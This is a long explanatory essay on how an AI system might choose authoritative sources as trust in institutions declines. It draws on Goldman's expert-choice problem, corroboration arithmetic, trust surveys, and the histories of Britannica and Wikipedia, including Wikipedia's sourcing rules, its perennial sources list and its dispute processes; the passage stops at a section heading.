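# Which sources an AI system should treat as authoritative when trust in institutions falls

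## What it means to defer to a source

A reference source is a work or system that people consult for facts and usually do not check. Printed encyclopedias long filled that role, and search engines, Wikipedia and now chatbots have taken over much of it. A chatbot answers questions in conversation using a language model, software that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Like the others, it needs a way to choose whom to believe whenever someone asks it for a fact. The choice gets harder when official bodies, newspapers or experts lose public trust, contradict one another or change their answers under political control.

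### Why people defer

Most of what anyone knows came from somebody else. A person who believes that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old has almost certainly never dated a rock, and knows even their own birthday only because others told them. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by Google researchers Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), points out that no individual has the time, ability or resources to master every subject. Checking a claim does not remove this dependence, since it usually means looking the claim up in another source.

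People defer to a source when they accept its statement as a reason to believe something, without checking the evidence behind it. A source that people treat this way has authority. For example, a customer defers to a pharmacist when he puts a packet back on the shelf because the pharmacist advised against mixing two medicines. Trust is how far people rely on a source, and trustworthiness is how far the source deserves that reliance. A driver who follows a navigation app and ignores the road signs trusts the app, which is trustworthy to the extent that its map matches the roads.

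Three further terms concern the people behind a source. Legitimacy means having acceptable grounds for setting rules that others must live with. Residents may accept a parking rule from a committee they elected but resent the same rule from a neighbour. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences, as a restaurant owner must explain a dirty kitchen to an inspector who can close it. Error correction is the process by which people notice a false statement, report it, judge it, change it and keep it from returning. If a bus timetable shows the wrong time, someone must replace the sheet at the stop and also correct the master file, or the next printing will repeat the mistake.

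### Choosing between rival experts

Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge, hold that a person may accept what others say by default, unless they have a stronger reason not to. That default doesn't help in a source conflict, where two sources give incompatible answers. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers a novice who has no opinion on the disputed question, or none they would rely on, and must decide which of two experts to believe without first becoming an expert. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts by third parties, signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

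Arguments help a novice choose between experts less than they seem to, because much of an expert's case rests on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth the novice cannot judge. The novice can still watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, that is some evidence that the first has greater expertise, but it is weak, because a well-coached witness can be just as quick and polished.

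Third-party appraisals include degrees, licences and professional posts. They reflect earlier agreement among experts, because the people who grant a credential first check that the candidate knows what they consider the basics of the field. An expert's interests are often easier for an outsider to find. Goldman cites an analysis of published studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those that drug companies paid for. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder to spot, because the colleagues a novice might ask have it too.

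Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence, but he has to explain how a novice who doesn't know the subject could check an expert's past answers. His solution is that a novice may be able to check a statement later even if they can't check it now. Almost nobody can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on the day will know. People who could never follow the calculation therefore have good reason to believe a forecaster who keeps getting such predictions right. This kind of checking is often hard in practice, because a juror cannot leave the courtroom to research two expert witnesses, and many disputed questions never become easy to settle.

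*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* proposes giving up the problem of how novices should choose between experts. It concedes that novices have little hope of settling the disputed issue for themselves, which was Goldman's reason for having them assess the experts instead. A chatbot is less able to give up the problem, because if someone asks it about a vaccine on which two medical bodies disagree, it has to respond somehow, even if only by declining to choose between them.

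### When agreement counts

People look first for agreement among sources, which is stronger evidence when the sources' errors are independent than when one source copies another. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent, a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. Both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They therefore agree 68% of the time, and when they agree, the answer is right with probability 0.64/0.68, or about 94%. If the second source instead copies the first, they always agree, but the answer is still right only 80% of the time, so the second source adds no evidence.

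Goldman makes the point with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a statement if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For one of these sources the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, which turns even odds into 4 to 1. If an independent second source agrees, it multiplies the odds by 4 again, giving 16 to 1. A copier multiplies them by 1, since it repeats the first source whether the claim is true or false. If the second source copies half the time and judges for itself otherwise, its ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and its agreement raises the odds to 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

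Counting how many sources agree can therefore mislead badly. Suppose ten newspapers print "yes" from a single agency report, two investigators working separately say "no", and all are 80% reliable. The newspapers share one source, so together they contribute a single factor of 4, while the investigators contribute 4 × 4 = 16, and the odds favour "no" by 4 to 1. The novice needs independent corroboration, which is agreement between sources that did not copy from each other or from a common origin.

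The philosopher David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by how many sources agree is often a bad idea, but denies that agreement from a non-independent source is always worthless. He holds that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples are unconvincing. An editor who reprints agency stories word for word, but only after throwing out the doubtful ones, does add weight to a story, because she is more likely to print it if it is true. Goldman's own test allows for this, because a second source passes if it would be more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. But it is hard for a reader, or for an AI system looking at ten near-identical web pages, to tell a careful editor from an automatic feed.

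### Losing trust and losing accuracy

A source's accuracy and people's trust in it can change independently. If the publisher of a tide table is involved in a scandal, some sailors may stop buying the table even though its times are still correct. A household may also keep trusting a medical handbook it has used for thirty years, although the dosages are now out of date. Better fact-checking would not bring back the sailors, and a campaign to increase confidence in the handbook would do harm.

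Opinion surveys measure how much people trust a source, not how accurate it is. In the 1970s, between 68% and 72% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that they had confidence in news reporting. By 2025 the share had fallen to 28%, according to Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.* The 2026 figure is 33%, and *U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026) attributes the rise mainly to Republicans. Their trust rose from 8% in 2025 (Axios, *Media trust hits new low across the political spectrum*) to 22% a year later (Fischer, 2026, *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*), while Democrats' trust went from 51% to 50%. The accuracy of American newspapers did not nearly triple in that year, and whatever raised Republicans' trust did not raise Democrats'.

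Trust is also low outside the press and outside the United States. Saad (2026) shows in *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* that average confidence in American institutions has stayed below 30% for five years. The Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its 2026 Digital News Report. It found that 37% trusted the news, the lowest share since the annual series began in 2015, and that trust fell in 29 of the markets.

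Meanwhile, the share of people who get news from chatbots weekly rose from 7% to 10%. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news and only 4% regularly click through to the original sources. The 44% is not directly comparable with the 37%, since people who distrust chatbots mostly do not become active users. The 4% is more informative because it shows how few of these readers regularly check the sources available to them.

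Interviews in *Where Information Comes From*, by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, help explain why. Regular chatbot users in the United States and India tended to treat the mere presence of links as proof of accuracy. One American reasoned that because you can always double-check, there is no need to. Well over half recalled getting a wrong answer at some point, but it did not put them off. They were far less forgiving of news organisations. The interviewers did not set out to measure how common these habits are, but the pattern is close to that of the medical handbook, since in both cases people knew of errors and used the source no less.

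A label can make people more likely to believe a headline even when the label is wrong. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,000 people rated 21 political headlines. One group saw no labels, while the others saw political-bias ratings from the news service Ground News, the same ratings inverted, or credibility assessments from ChatGPT. All three kinds of label raised perceived accuracy, including the inverted ratings. Despite the paper's title, the genuine Ground News ratings raised it slightly more than ChatGPT's assessments did. But ChatGPT's assessments worked about equally well across political groups, while conservatives tended to discount Ground News. The comparison is uneven because one label rates bias and the other credibility. Still, a chatbot's assessment may reach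 people who no longer listen to the publishers, newspapers and agencies that usually decide which claims are presented to the public as established, which makes it more important which sources the chatbot relies on.

### Where an AI system defers

An AI system can defer to a source in training, in retrieval, in citation and in the wording of its answer. Suppose a user asks for the population of a country whose government may have inflated its census.

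The model picks up patterns from its training text. If thousands of pages repeat the census figure, the model will tend to repeat it too, and no one can point to the page responsible. Developers keep many details of their training collections private, which makes this hard for outsiders to examine. They also use human feedback to adjust the model's answers, which adds the raters' judgement to that of the original writers.

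Retrieval is the step in which the system fetches documents and gives them to the language model. A search that favours government websites will return the census figure again. A wider search may also return a lower estimate from independent demographers, which gives the model a source conflict. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that it remains largely unclear how current models weigh conflicting documents.

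A citation identifies the source the system offers as support for its answer. A useful citation also helps the user find out who published the statement, who owns or funds the publisher, and where the statement first came from. A link alone does not do this. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) requires that users be able to tell whether the source supports the specific claim, see why the system selected it, and contest the answer if it does not withstand scrutiny. A link to the statistics office's home page does not meet that standard.

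An AI system's wording can show or hide its deference to a source. If it writes "The country has 40 million people," it adopts the government's figure as fact. If it writes "The census counted 40 million," it attributes the figure. If it writes "The census counted 40 million, but independent demographers estimate 34 million," it reports the conflict and leaves the user to judge. All three sentences could be based on the same documents and include the same links.

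### Whether a chatbot can be an authority

Users often treat the chatbot itself as an authority, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether it could ever be one.

In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), the philosopher P.D. Magnus argues that a chatbot is "just not the sort of thing which could be an authority", because a language model represents discourse and has no independent connection to the world that discourse is about. It therefore produces true and false sentences in the same way. Magnus also finds problems with the other ways people judge an unfamiliar source. Expert style is no guide, because the model can imitate it without the knowledge that normally comes with it. Readers can reject an implausible answer, but an answer's plausibility gives them no reason to trust it. Testing the chatbot on what one already knows doesn't work either, because it can be good on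 one topic and very bad on a closely related one. ChatGPT gave Magnus decent answers about a well-known argument in the philosophy of science but terrible ones about a closely related thesis, which it once attributed to two people other than those it is named after.

His remaining method is to consult several sources, but sources that copy from one another provide less evidence than independent ones. CNTI's interviewees most commonly verified an answer by asking a second chatbot. If both models learned from largely the same text, their agreement may be little better evidence than a single answer.

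*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) compares human and machine judgement at seven stages and finds a break at each: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causality, metacognition (monitoring one's own uncertainty) and value. It calls the result "Epistemia", a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation. Readers had to judge the documents a search engine returned, whereas a chatbot gives them one finished answer. On this view, the harm remains even when the answer is correct, because the user never judged it. Giving the model documents to draw on makes it more convincing but no more knowledgeable.

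Much of that complaint would also apply to a printed encyclopedia, whose readers received finished answers and rarely judged the evidence, but an editor had already done some of that judging. Marchal and colleagues think something in or around a chatbot could do comparable work. They leave aside whether the system has beliefs and ask how it performs. In their view, an AI system would earn trust through demonstrated competence, through falsifiability (showing its evidence and stating what would prove it wrong) and through behaviour such as honesty about the limits of its knowledge. They work for a company that sells such systems, which is the kind of interest Goldman tells novices to look for. They also acknowledge that current models fall short of this standard, since the models are often overconfident and the reasoning they display may not be the reasoning that produced the answer.

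Some of the case against chatbots is out of date. Magnus's examples come from 2023. In one, a judge fined lawyers for citing court cases invented by a version of ChatGPT that could not consult a legal database. Newer research agents search, compare findings across several sources and change course when the sources conflict, which also counts against the idea that a model can only continue a text. Nor does an authority need to have beliefs. Magnus himself believes a shop's website, which has none, when it lists an item as out of stock.

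His objection about uneven reliability is harder to dismiss. Goldman's novice can trust an astronomer's next eclipse prediction because the last twenty were correct. A chatbot's record on eclipses is a poor guide to its record on drug doses, and the developer may change the model between one question and the next. Someone would have to keep a separate track record for each subject and version. As a step in this direction, Marchal and colleagues propose public thresholds for acceptable error in fields such as medicine and law, a public log of significant model updates, and formal retraction of outputs that prove false.

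## Encyclopedias: from named experts to rules about sources

### Named experts in print

The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* first appeared in Edinburgh between 1768 and 1771, and its publishers gradually built its authority on the people who wrote it. The editors chose a specialist for each major subject and printed the author's initials at the end of the article, which readers could look up in a list of contributors. For the 1926 volumes, the editors recruited Albert Einstein to write on space-time and Sigmund Freud on psychoanalysis. Few readers could judge either man's reasoning, but they had what Goldman calls a third-party appraisal, because an editor had chosen the author, usually after the author's profession had recognised them.

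A reader who spotted a mistake in Encyclopaedia Britannica could write to the publisher, where an editor judged the complaint. For a long time, any correction had to wait for a new edition, and the ninth took from 1875 to 1889 to come out. From the 1930s the publisher reprinted the set regularly and revised some articles each time, but people who already owned a set still had the old text. That was still true in 2005, when a twelve-year-old in London found several inaccuracies in the entries on Poland and the wildlife of eastern Europe.

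Sales and reputation were the main checks on the publisher, and critics had no right of appeal. The physicist Harvey Einbinder filled a book, *The Myth of the Britannica* (1964), with the mistakes and obsolete articles he found, but the publisher still decided whether to act on them.

### The Beria pages

Central control is dangerous when the people who hold it have aims other than accuracy. The *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* was a state publication, and the fifth volume of its second edition, printed in 1950, included an admiring article on Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, with a portrait. Beria's rivals arrested him in June 1953 and had him shot that December. The publisher then sent subscribers replacement pages that left him out and expanded the Bering Sea entry and others near it. It advised them to cut out pages 21 to 24 and the portrait with scissors or a razor blade, and to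 paste in the new pages.

This is a case of capture, in which people control an institution and use its standing for ends other than accuracy. The correction procedure was better than Britannica's, because the new text reached copies people had already bought. But the officials who decided what counted as a correction answered to the Soviet leadership, not to readers. Printing on paper limited the damage, because some libraries abroad kept the old pages along with the new, and anyone could compare them.

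### Nupedia's seven stages

In March 2000 the American internet entrepreneur Jimmy Wales launched Nupedia, a free online encyclopedia, with the philosopher Larry Sanger as its editor-in-chief. They kept Britannica's model of expert authorship but did not pay the experts. An editor assigned each topic and found a lead reviewer, who assessed the draft. The draft then went through an open review, a copy-edit, an open copy-edit and final approval. Every stage depended on a volunteer finding the time, and Nupedia approved only 21 articles in its first year. It closed in 2003 with about two dozen articles.

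Wales and Sanger started Wikipedia in January 2001 to produce drafts for Nupedia. Anyone could write or change an article anonymously, and within a year there were about 18,000 articles. Readers usually didn't know who had written an article, so they could no longer rely on the author's credentials. The volunteers who write Wikipedia, known as editors, gave readers another reason to believe the articles by making rules about where the statements in them could come from.

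### What replaced the expert

Suppose Wikipedia says a local bridge is 410 metres long, but an engineer has measured it and knows it is 412. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, she can't change the figure until a reliable source has published the right one. A reliable source here is an independent publication with a reputation for checking facts. An earlier version of the policy described the test as "verifiability, not truth". Whoever adds or restores a statement has to supply the source, and other editors may remove material that lacks one. The engineer's expertise can still count, but mainly through what she has published.

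She might try to get round the rule by combining sources. If an inspection report records corroded bolts on the bridge and a textbook explains that corroded bolts can fail, she still can't write that the bridge is unsafe. That would break Wikipedia's no original research policy, because neither source contains that conclusion. The policy gives an example of two sentences about the United Nations. Both mention its aim of keeping the peace, but one adds that there have been 160 wars since its creation, and the other that there have been "only 160 wars". The facts are the same, but the first sentence implies that the UN has failed and the second that it has succeeded. The policy does allow simple arithmetic. Its drawback is that Wikipedia can't point out even an obvious connection until someone else has published it. Chatbots have no such limit, and users often ask them to draw this kind of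 conclusion.

Other rules cover what to do when published sources disagree. Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy originally aimed for writing that supporters and opponents of an idea could both accept. Editors now follow a more exact rule called due weight, under which they describe every significant view that reliable sources have published, in proportion to its prominence in those sources. If nine engineering studies find the bridge safe and one does not, the article should reflect that balance. A poll showing that most residents expect the bridge to collapse would not change the balance, nor would the editors' private opinions. A view that almost nobody holds stays out of the main article even if its supporter can prove it. When similarly reputable sources contradict each other, editors describe both positions and attribute them, as with the two population figures in the previous section.

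Editors also prefer secondary sources, which analyse events from a distance, to primary sources such as witness statements, census tables and papers reporting a single experiment. They may cite a primary source for a plain fact, but they need a secondary source for any interpretation of it. A secondary source isn't always independent. A company can pay a historian to write its history, for example, so editors also have to check whether the writer has a stake in the events.

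In 2005 the journal *Nature* tested how this system compared with Britannica's. It asked experts to review 42 pairs of science articles without telling them which encyclopedia each came from. They found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, with four serious errors in each. Britannica called the study "fatally flawed", partly because some reviewers had seen excerpts or text from its other publications. It also pointed out that even by *Nature*'s count, Wikipedia had about a third more inaccuracies. *Nature* stood by its result. The study suggested that, at least in science, an encyclopedia without appointed experts could come fairly close in accuracy to one that had them. But 42 science articles from 2005 can't show how accurate Wikipedia is now or how it handles politics.

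### A stricter rule for medicine

A newspaper can be a good enough source for an election result but usually not for a drug's effects. Under Wikipedia's guideline on biomedical sources, editors should base medical claims on reviews of the research, standard textbooks and guidelines from recognised expert bodies. They should normally avoid single studies and health stories in the general press. In support, the guideline cites two attempts to repeat published research. Scientists at the drug company Bayer reproduced only about 20 to 25% of the prominent studies they examined, and scientists at Amgen reproduced 6 of 53.

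The guideline also shows how the wording should change as evidence accumulates. After one large trial of vitamin E and selenium, an editor could write that a study published in 2010 found no reduction in prostate cancer. Once reviews confirmed the result, the article could state as fact that neither supplement lowers the risk.

Editors may not set aside a systematic review in favour of a single study because they personally object to who funded the review. This is in tension with Goldman's advice to look for signs of interest, though the guideline does warn against journal supplements that industry sponsors. Without the restriction, editors could reject evidence for any conclusion they disliked by objecting to its funding. The guideline also relies heavily on official bodies, including the World Health Organization and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. Editors who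 follow it will repeat those bodies' mistakes, including any that a government imposes on those bodies.

### The *Daily Mail*, from complaint to rating

All these rules depend on knowing which publications are reliable. Editors argue about individual cases on a public page called the reliable sources noticeboard. Press Gazette reported that, according to the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, editors had been discussing the British tabloid the *Daily Mail* since at least early 2015. In January 2017 an editor whom JOE.ie identified by the username Hillbillyholiday proposed prohibiting it as a source. The proposal opened a request for comment, a formal discussion that any editor may join.

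The debate lasted about a month. Wikipedia's editors don't decide such questions by vote, as The Outline explained, and whoever closes a discussion is supposed to weigh the arguments. Supporters of the proposal cited the Daily Mail's reputation for "poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication". Some opponents replied that it was reliable on certain subjects. BetaNews' *Wikipedia bans use of Daily Mail as a source* quotes the response that better sources should exist on those subjects too. The closing statement of 8 February 2017, partly reproduced in The Wikipedian's *What's the Truth, What's the Use?*, found the Daily Mail "generally unreliable" and generally prohibited its use, especially where better sources exist.

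That answer works less well when the *Mail* is the only paper with a story. Wikipedia had about 10,000 links to the *Mail* at the time, and a spokesman for Wikimedia UK told The Outline that editors would have to judge whether to trust such a story or delete it. Wikipedia's deprecated sources page suggests that it may be reasonable to assume the material is wrong. This is sensible if other papers would have picked up a true story, but much less so for an exclusive interview or a subject that they neglect.

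The *Mail* became the first "deprecated" source. Editors upheld the decision in 2019 after a challenge, and deprecated *The Mail on Sunday* in November 2020. Deprecation is weaker than a ban. An experienced editor who tries to cite a deprecated source normally sees a warning they can dismiss. If an unregistered user or new account adds a link to one, a program usually removes it. Editors can still cite the source for uncontroversial facts about itself. They may also make exceptions, and the 2017 decision recorded the view that the *Mail* may have been more reliable in the past.

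### The perennial sources list

By 2018 editors were repeating the same arguments so often that they started a page, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, to summarise the results. The page, usually called the perennial sources list, sorts sources into five main categories.

| Rating | Meaning | Use in articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Good reputation for checking facts and correcting errors | Normal, within the source's field | *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* |
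| No consensus | Editors disagree, or reliability depends on circumstances | Case by case | *National Review*, *Salon* |
| Generally unreliable | Questionable in most cases | Rare, and never for information about a living person | *The Daily Wire*, *Daily Kos* |
| Deprecated | Formal agreement that the source almost always falls below the standard | Generally prohibited, with narrow exceptions | *Daily Mail*, Occupy Democrats, RT |
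| Blacklisted | Persistent abuse, usually spam | Software blocks links unless editors approve an exception | Natural News, ZoomInfo |

Editors can add a source to the list after one uninterrupted request for comment on the noticeboard, or after two significant discussions. Some of those discussions need only two participants, so a rating that thousands of editors later follow may rest on very few opinions. Many more editors took part in the best-known decisions, including over 100 in the debates about Fox News. Unless a request for comment is clearly out of date, only a newer one can overturn it. If nobody has discussed a source on the noticeboard for four calendar years, the list marks the discussion as stale, but the old rating normally stands.

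Ratings can differ by subject and date. In 2010 editors judged Fox News politically biased but generally reliable. They lowered its rating for politics and science in 2020, partly because of its coverage of COVID-19, and by June 2024 they rated it "generally unreliable" on both. The technology site CNET has separate ratings for three periods because its standards fell after a change of owner and again when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI.

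Wikipedia's reliability rating for the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a Jewish organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, depends on the subject. In 2024, after a two-month discussion among 120 editors, Wikipedia downgraded the ADL to "generally unreliable" on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict but kept its good rating on hate groups and extremism in the United States. More than 40 Jewish organisations objected. The Wikimedia Foundation replied that it does not intervene in the community's ratings, so the critics had to persuade the volunteer editors instead.

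The ratings strongly affect which citations stay in articles. Aitolkyn Baigutanova and colleagues found in 2023 that after editors deprecated or blacklisted a source, the median time a citation to it survived fell by more than two-thirds.

### Does the list lean left?

Sanger has become the best-known critic of the list. His nine theses for reforming Wikipedia include "Abolish source blacklists", according to a summary in The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia volunteers. He objects especially to the ratings of American right-wing outlets, and argues that Wikipedia now favours a perspective that is "globalist", academic, secular and progressive. He would let editors write competing articles on the same subject, each from a declared point of view. Conservative campaigners make a similar complaint. *Wikipedia Co-Founder Jimmy Wales Defends Blacklist Previously Exposed by MRC*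 (Olohan, 2025), published on NewsBusters, a site run by the American conservative group Media Research Center, describes the list as in effect a blacklist of right-leaning outlets.

Sanger also attacks the rule of due weight. He argues that editors who refuse to give "false balance" to minority views are choosing which views to favor without regard to how many people hold each one. In *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*, he adds that a supposed consensus may not be one if it takes one side of a controversy and needs enforcement.

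Right-wing outlets have fared badly in editors' ratings. In 2019 editors deprecated *The Epoch Times*, One America News Network, *The Daily Caller* and *The Gateway Pundit*, all of which supported Donald Trump. These ratings would show political bias only if editors had treated equally inaccurate left-wing outlets more leniently, and testing that requires a separate measure of accuracy.

Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza came closest to such a test in *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2024). They compared the political leanings of the news outlets that Wikipedia cites and found a moderate but systematic liberal lean, which remained after they accounted for the outlets' factual reliability. This supports part of Sanger's case, but they studied citations, which depend on much more than the list. Their reliability scores came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a ratings website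 that could share the same lean. Earlier studies from Harvard Business School found Wikipedia significantly more biased than Britannica, but attributed this more to the length of its articles than to slanted editing.

The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson described in 2023 how Wikipedia's community of editors had changed. As Wikipedia took a firmer line against pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, many editors on the losing side of those disputes left. According to Steinsson, that side included editors sympathetic to conservatism as well as supporters of fringe theories. The departures may have improved articles on medicine but narrowed the range of political opinion among the editors who rate newspapers as sources.

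Defenders of the list reply that it separates bias from unreliability. *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Daily Telegraph* are conservative and have the top rating, while the left-wing sites Occupy Democrats, *The Grayzone* and *MintPress News* are deprecated. Anyone can read the reasons in the public noticeboard debates. Stephen Harrison, who covers Wikipedia for *Slate*, has called its decisions generally careful, but thinks editors could explain better why they don't always treat advocacy groups as reliable.

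This reply answers the charge of a simple blacklist, but it can't rule out a milder bias in close cases. It is a stronger argument against Sanger's remedies. If public opinion decided the weight of each view, an article on vaccines would have to change with the polls. And a reader faced with two competing articles would be in the same position as Goldman's novice.

In November 2025 Wales criticised the neutrality of the article "Gaza genocide", which stated in Wikipedia's own voice that Israel was committing genocide. According to *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026), he proposed an opening that would instead report that governments, charities and legal bodies had both made and rejected the accusation. Editors who had spent a lot of time weighing the evidence were angry, and one pointed out that Wales "is just an editor". The due-weight rule did not settle the argument, because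 the two sides disagreed about whether the dispute was serious enough to keep Wikipedia from stating the conclusion as fact.

### What the list takes from the press

Another weakness is that a source's rating depends heavily on its reputation, which comes partly from other sources that editors already consider reliable. If the leading newspapers make the same mistake, the rules give editors little reason to doubt them. In 2004 *The New York Times* admitted that some of its reporting on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion had not been as rigorous as it should have been. An editor who followed the sourcing rules in 2002 could have repeated those reports with good citations.

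Counting citations can overstate how many independent sources support a claim. Wikipedia's perennial sources list rates reports from the news agency Agence France-Presse as generally reliable wherever they appear, so several citations may lead back to a single report.

Each language edition of Wikipedia makes its own decisions about sources. The Persian edition relies heavily on Iranian state media, including several outlets that the English edition has deprecated. In 2022 a European Union team that tracks disinformation found that the Russian, Arabic and Spanish editions, among others, cited pro-Russian sites that the English edition had blacklisted.

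### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Early in 2025 editors deprecated and blacklisted the Heritage Foundation, an American conservative think tank, after press reports that it planned to identify anonymous Wikipedia editors. The blacklisting was meant to protect editors from links that might expose them, rather than to judge accuracy, but it also gave critics another conservative example to cite. Editors also held a new request for comment that year on *Science-Based Medicine*, a website that criticises unproven treatments. By June, Wikipedia's perennial sources list placed it in the middle category, with a note describing it as generally reliable, which an AI system that read only the coloured labels would miss. A companion page, *Further classification*, explains that editors should consider any source in the middle category more carefully before using it.

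In February 2026 Wikipedia editors deprecated archive.today, a site that saves copies of web pages. The Signpost (2026) reported that the site had been used to flood a blog with traffic and that some archived content had been altered. Wikipedia had about 695,000 links to the site, many of them meant to show what another source had originally published. If someone can alter a saved copy, a citation can look sound even though the evidence behind it has changed. The same month, editors ruled out Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI, as a source.

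Sanger's campaign led the community to ban him in June 2026, after a long discussion (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026, *An exclusive club*). Editors accused him of canvassing because he had asked his 90,000 followers on X to support his proposed "WikiProject Intellectual Diversity". Rules against canvassing exist to keep outside crowds from swamping a discussion among a few dozen volunteers. But only a discussion among editors can change a source's rating, and Sanger, the list's most prominent critic, can no longer take part.

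## How Wikipedia settles disputes and corrects errors

Editors use source ratings to decide which publications they may cite, but most disagreements on Wikipedia are about a particular sentence. Wikipedia has no editor-in-chief to settle these, so volunteers argue them out, mostly in public, and can go through a series of forums if they can't agree.

### From edit to arbitration

Suppose someone adds "Engineers consider the bridge unsafe" to the article on the bridge and cites a local newspaper. On most pages the sentence appears immediately. A second editor reads the newspaper story, finds that it quotes only one engineer, and reverts the change, restoring the previous text. Both editors can still change the article, but they can't make their version stay. Repeatedly undoing each other's work is called an edit war, and an administrator will usually block anyone who reverts the same page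 more than three times in 24 hours.

Editors who disagree about a change are supposed to discuss it on the article's public talk page. According to Steinsson's *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (2023), the old text normally stays in place until editors reach a consensus for changing it. In a dispute over whether a bridge was unsafe, for example, they might settle on "One engineer told the newspaper that the bridge was unsafe." Requiring consensus keeps articles stable, but it favours the text that was there first, and a determined minority can hold up an improvement.

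If discussion on the talk page doesn't settle the dispute, either editor can open a request for comment, which brings in people who have never looked at the article. Anyone who ignores the result risks a sanction, though a later discussion can overturn that result. A request for comment can't override the core policies, so editors can't keep a claim that no reliable source has published, even if they all agree to. For a narrower question, the editors can go to a noticeboard. People at the sources noticeboard can advise on whether the newspaper is reliable enough for this claim, and another noticeboard deals with neutrality.

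Administrators are volunteers who can block accounts and lock or delete pages. The English edition has about 820, and a candidate generally needs support from about 75% of the editors who vote. Their powers cover conduct, so an administrator who locks the bridge article during an edit war has no more say than any other editor over whether to describe the bridge as unsafe.

The Arbitration Committee, 15 editors elected by the community in a secret ballot, takes cases that nobody else has resolved. It can ban people, remove administrators and restrict who may write about a subject, but it too mainly judges behaviour. In January 2025 it barred editors on both sides from writing about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and left the wording of the articles to the remaining editors.

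Wikipedia has no body that makes final rulings on facts. Abusive editors can lose disputes even when they are right, and polite editors can last a long time despite being wrong. Britta Gustafson, who has edited since Wikipedia's first year, recommends in a 2026 article for Techdirt that editors bring the best sources, stay calm and escalate one step at a time. She thinks the process mostly works, but admits that it takes a lot of skill and patience, which gives an advantage to people with more free time.

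The public edit history makes all this easier to check. It lists each version of an article with the time, the account responsible and often a short reason, so a reader can find out when the word "unsafe" appeared and what source came with it. Editors can also look through an account's other edits, and may notice that it only praises one construction company. Britannica never showed its readers a comparable record. But usernames rarely reveal who someone is or who pays them, and the history doesn't record arrangements made in a private chat.

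### How many errors, and how long they last

Britannica complained, among other things, that *Nature* had not checked its reviewers' criticisms in its 2005 comparison of Britannica and Wikipedia. *Nature* replied that the review was blind, so any mistakes should have affected both encyclopedias about equally. Volunteers used the reviewers' lists to correct the Wikipedia articles in the weeks after the comparison appeared, so the error count was soon out of date.

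Later studies of Wikipedia's accuracy found different results for different subjects. Lucy Holman Rector checked nine history articles in 2008 and put Wikipedia's accuracy at 80%, against 95 to 96% for the other reference works. The same year, Kevin Clauson and colleagues looked up 80 questions about medicines in Wikipedia and in Medscape Drug Reference, a database for professionals. They found answers to 40% of the questions in Wikipedia and 82.5% in Medscape, with no factual errors in Wikipedia's answers and four in Medscape's. In 2014 Jona Kräenbring and colleagues compared Wikipedia articles on 100 drugs with pharmacology textbooks. They rated the articles 99.7% accurate but only 84% complete, and a missing warning can matter as much to a patient as a false statement.

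Obvious vandalism usually disappears quickly. Fernanda Viégas and colleagues reported in 2004 that half of all mass deletions lasted less than three minutes. Reid Priedhorsky and colleagues estimated in 2007 that editors repaired 42% of damage before anyone was likely to have seen it. Programs now do much of this work. A 2013 study by Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker reported that the typical repair time nearly doubled when ClueBot NG, one of the main programs, stopped running for a time.

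Plausible falsehoods last longer. In 2004 the researcher Alexander Halavais planted 13 errors, and editors removed all of them within hours. But he used a single account, so anyone who caught one error could find the rest in its edit history. Magnus, the philosopher who doubts that a chatbot can be an authority, later ran a harder test. He spread 36 small false claims across articles on philosophers so that they were hard to connect, and editors removed between a third and a half within 48 hours. He then removed the rest himself.

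Whole articles can be false too. Srijan Kumar and colleagues found in 2016 that editors exposed most hoax articles within a day, but about one in a hundred survived for more than a year. One hoax described the "Bicholim conflict", a seventeenth-century war in India that never happened. The article stayed up from 2007 to 2012 and was rated a "good article" for most of that time. The reviewer who approved the rating had apparently accepted sources that did not exist. How quickly editors fix busy pages is therefore a poor guide to how long a careful hoax will last on a page that few people read.

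### The Seigenthaler biography

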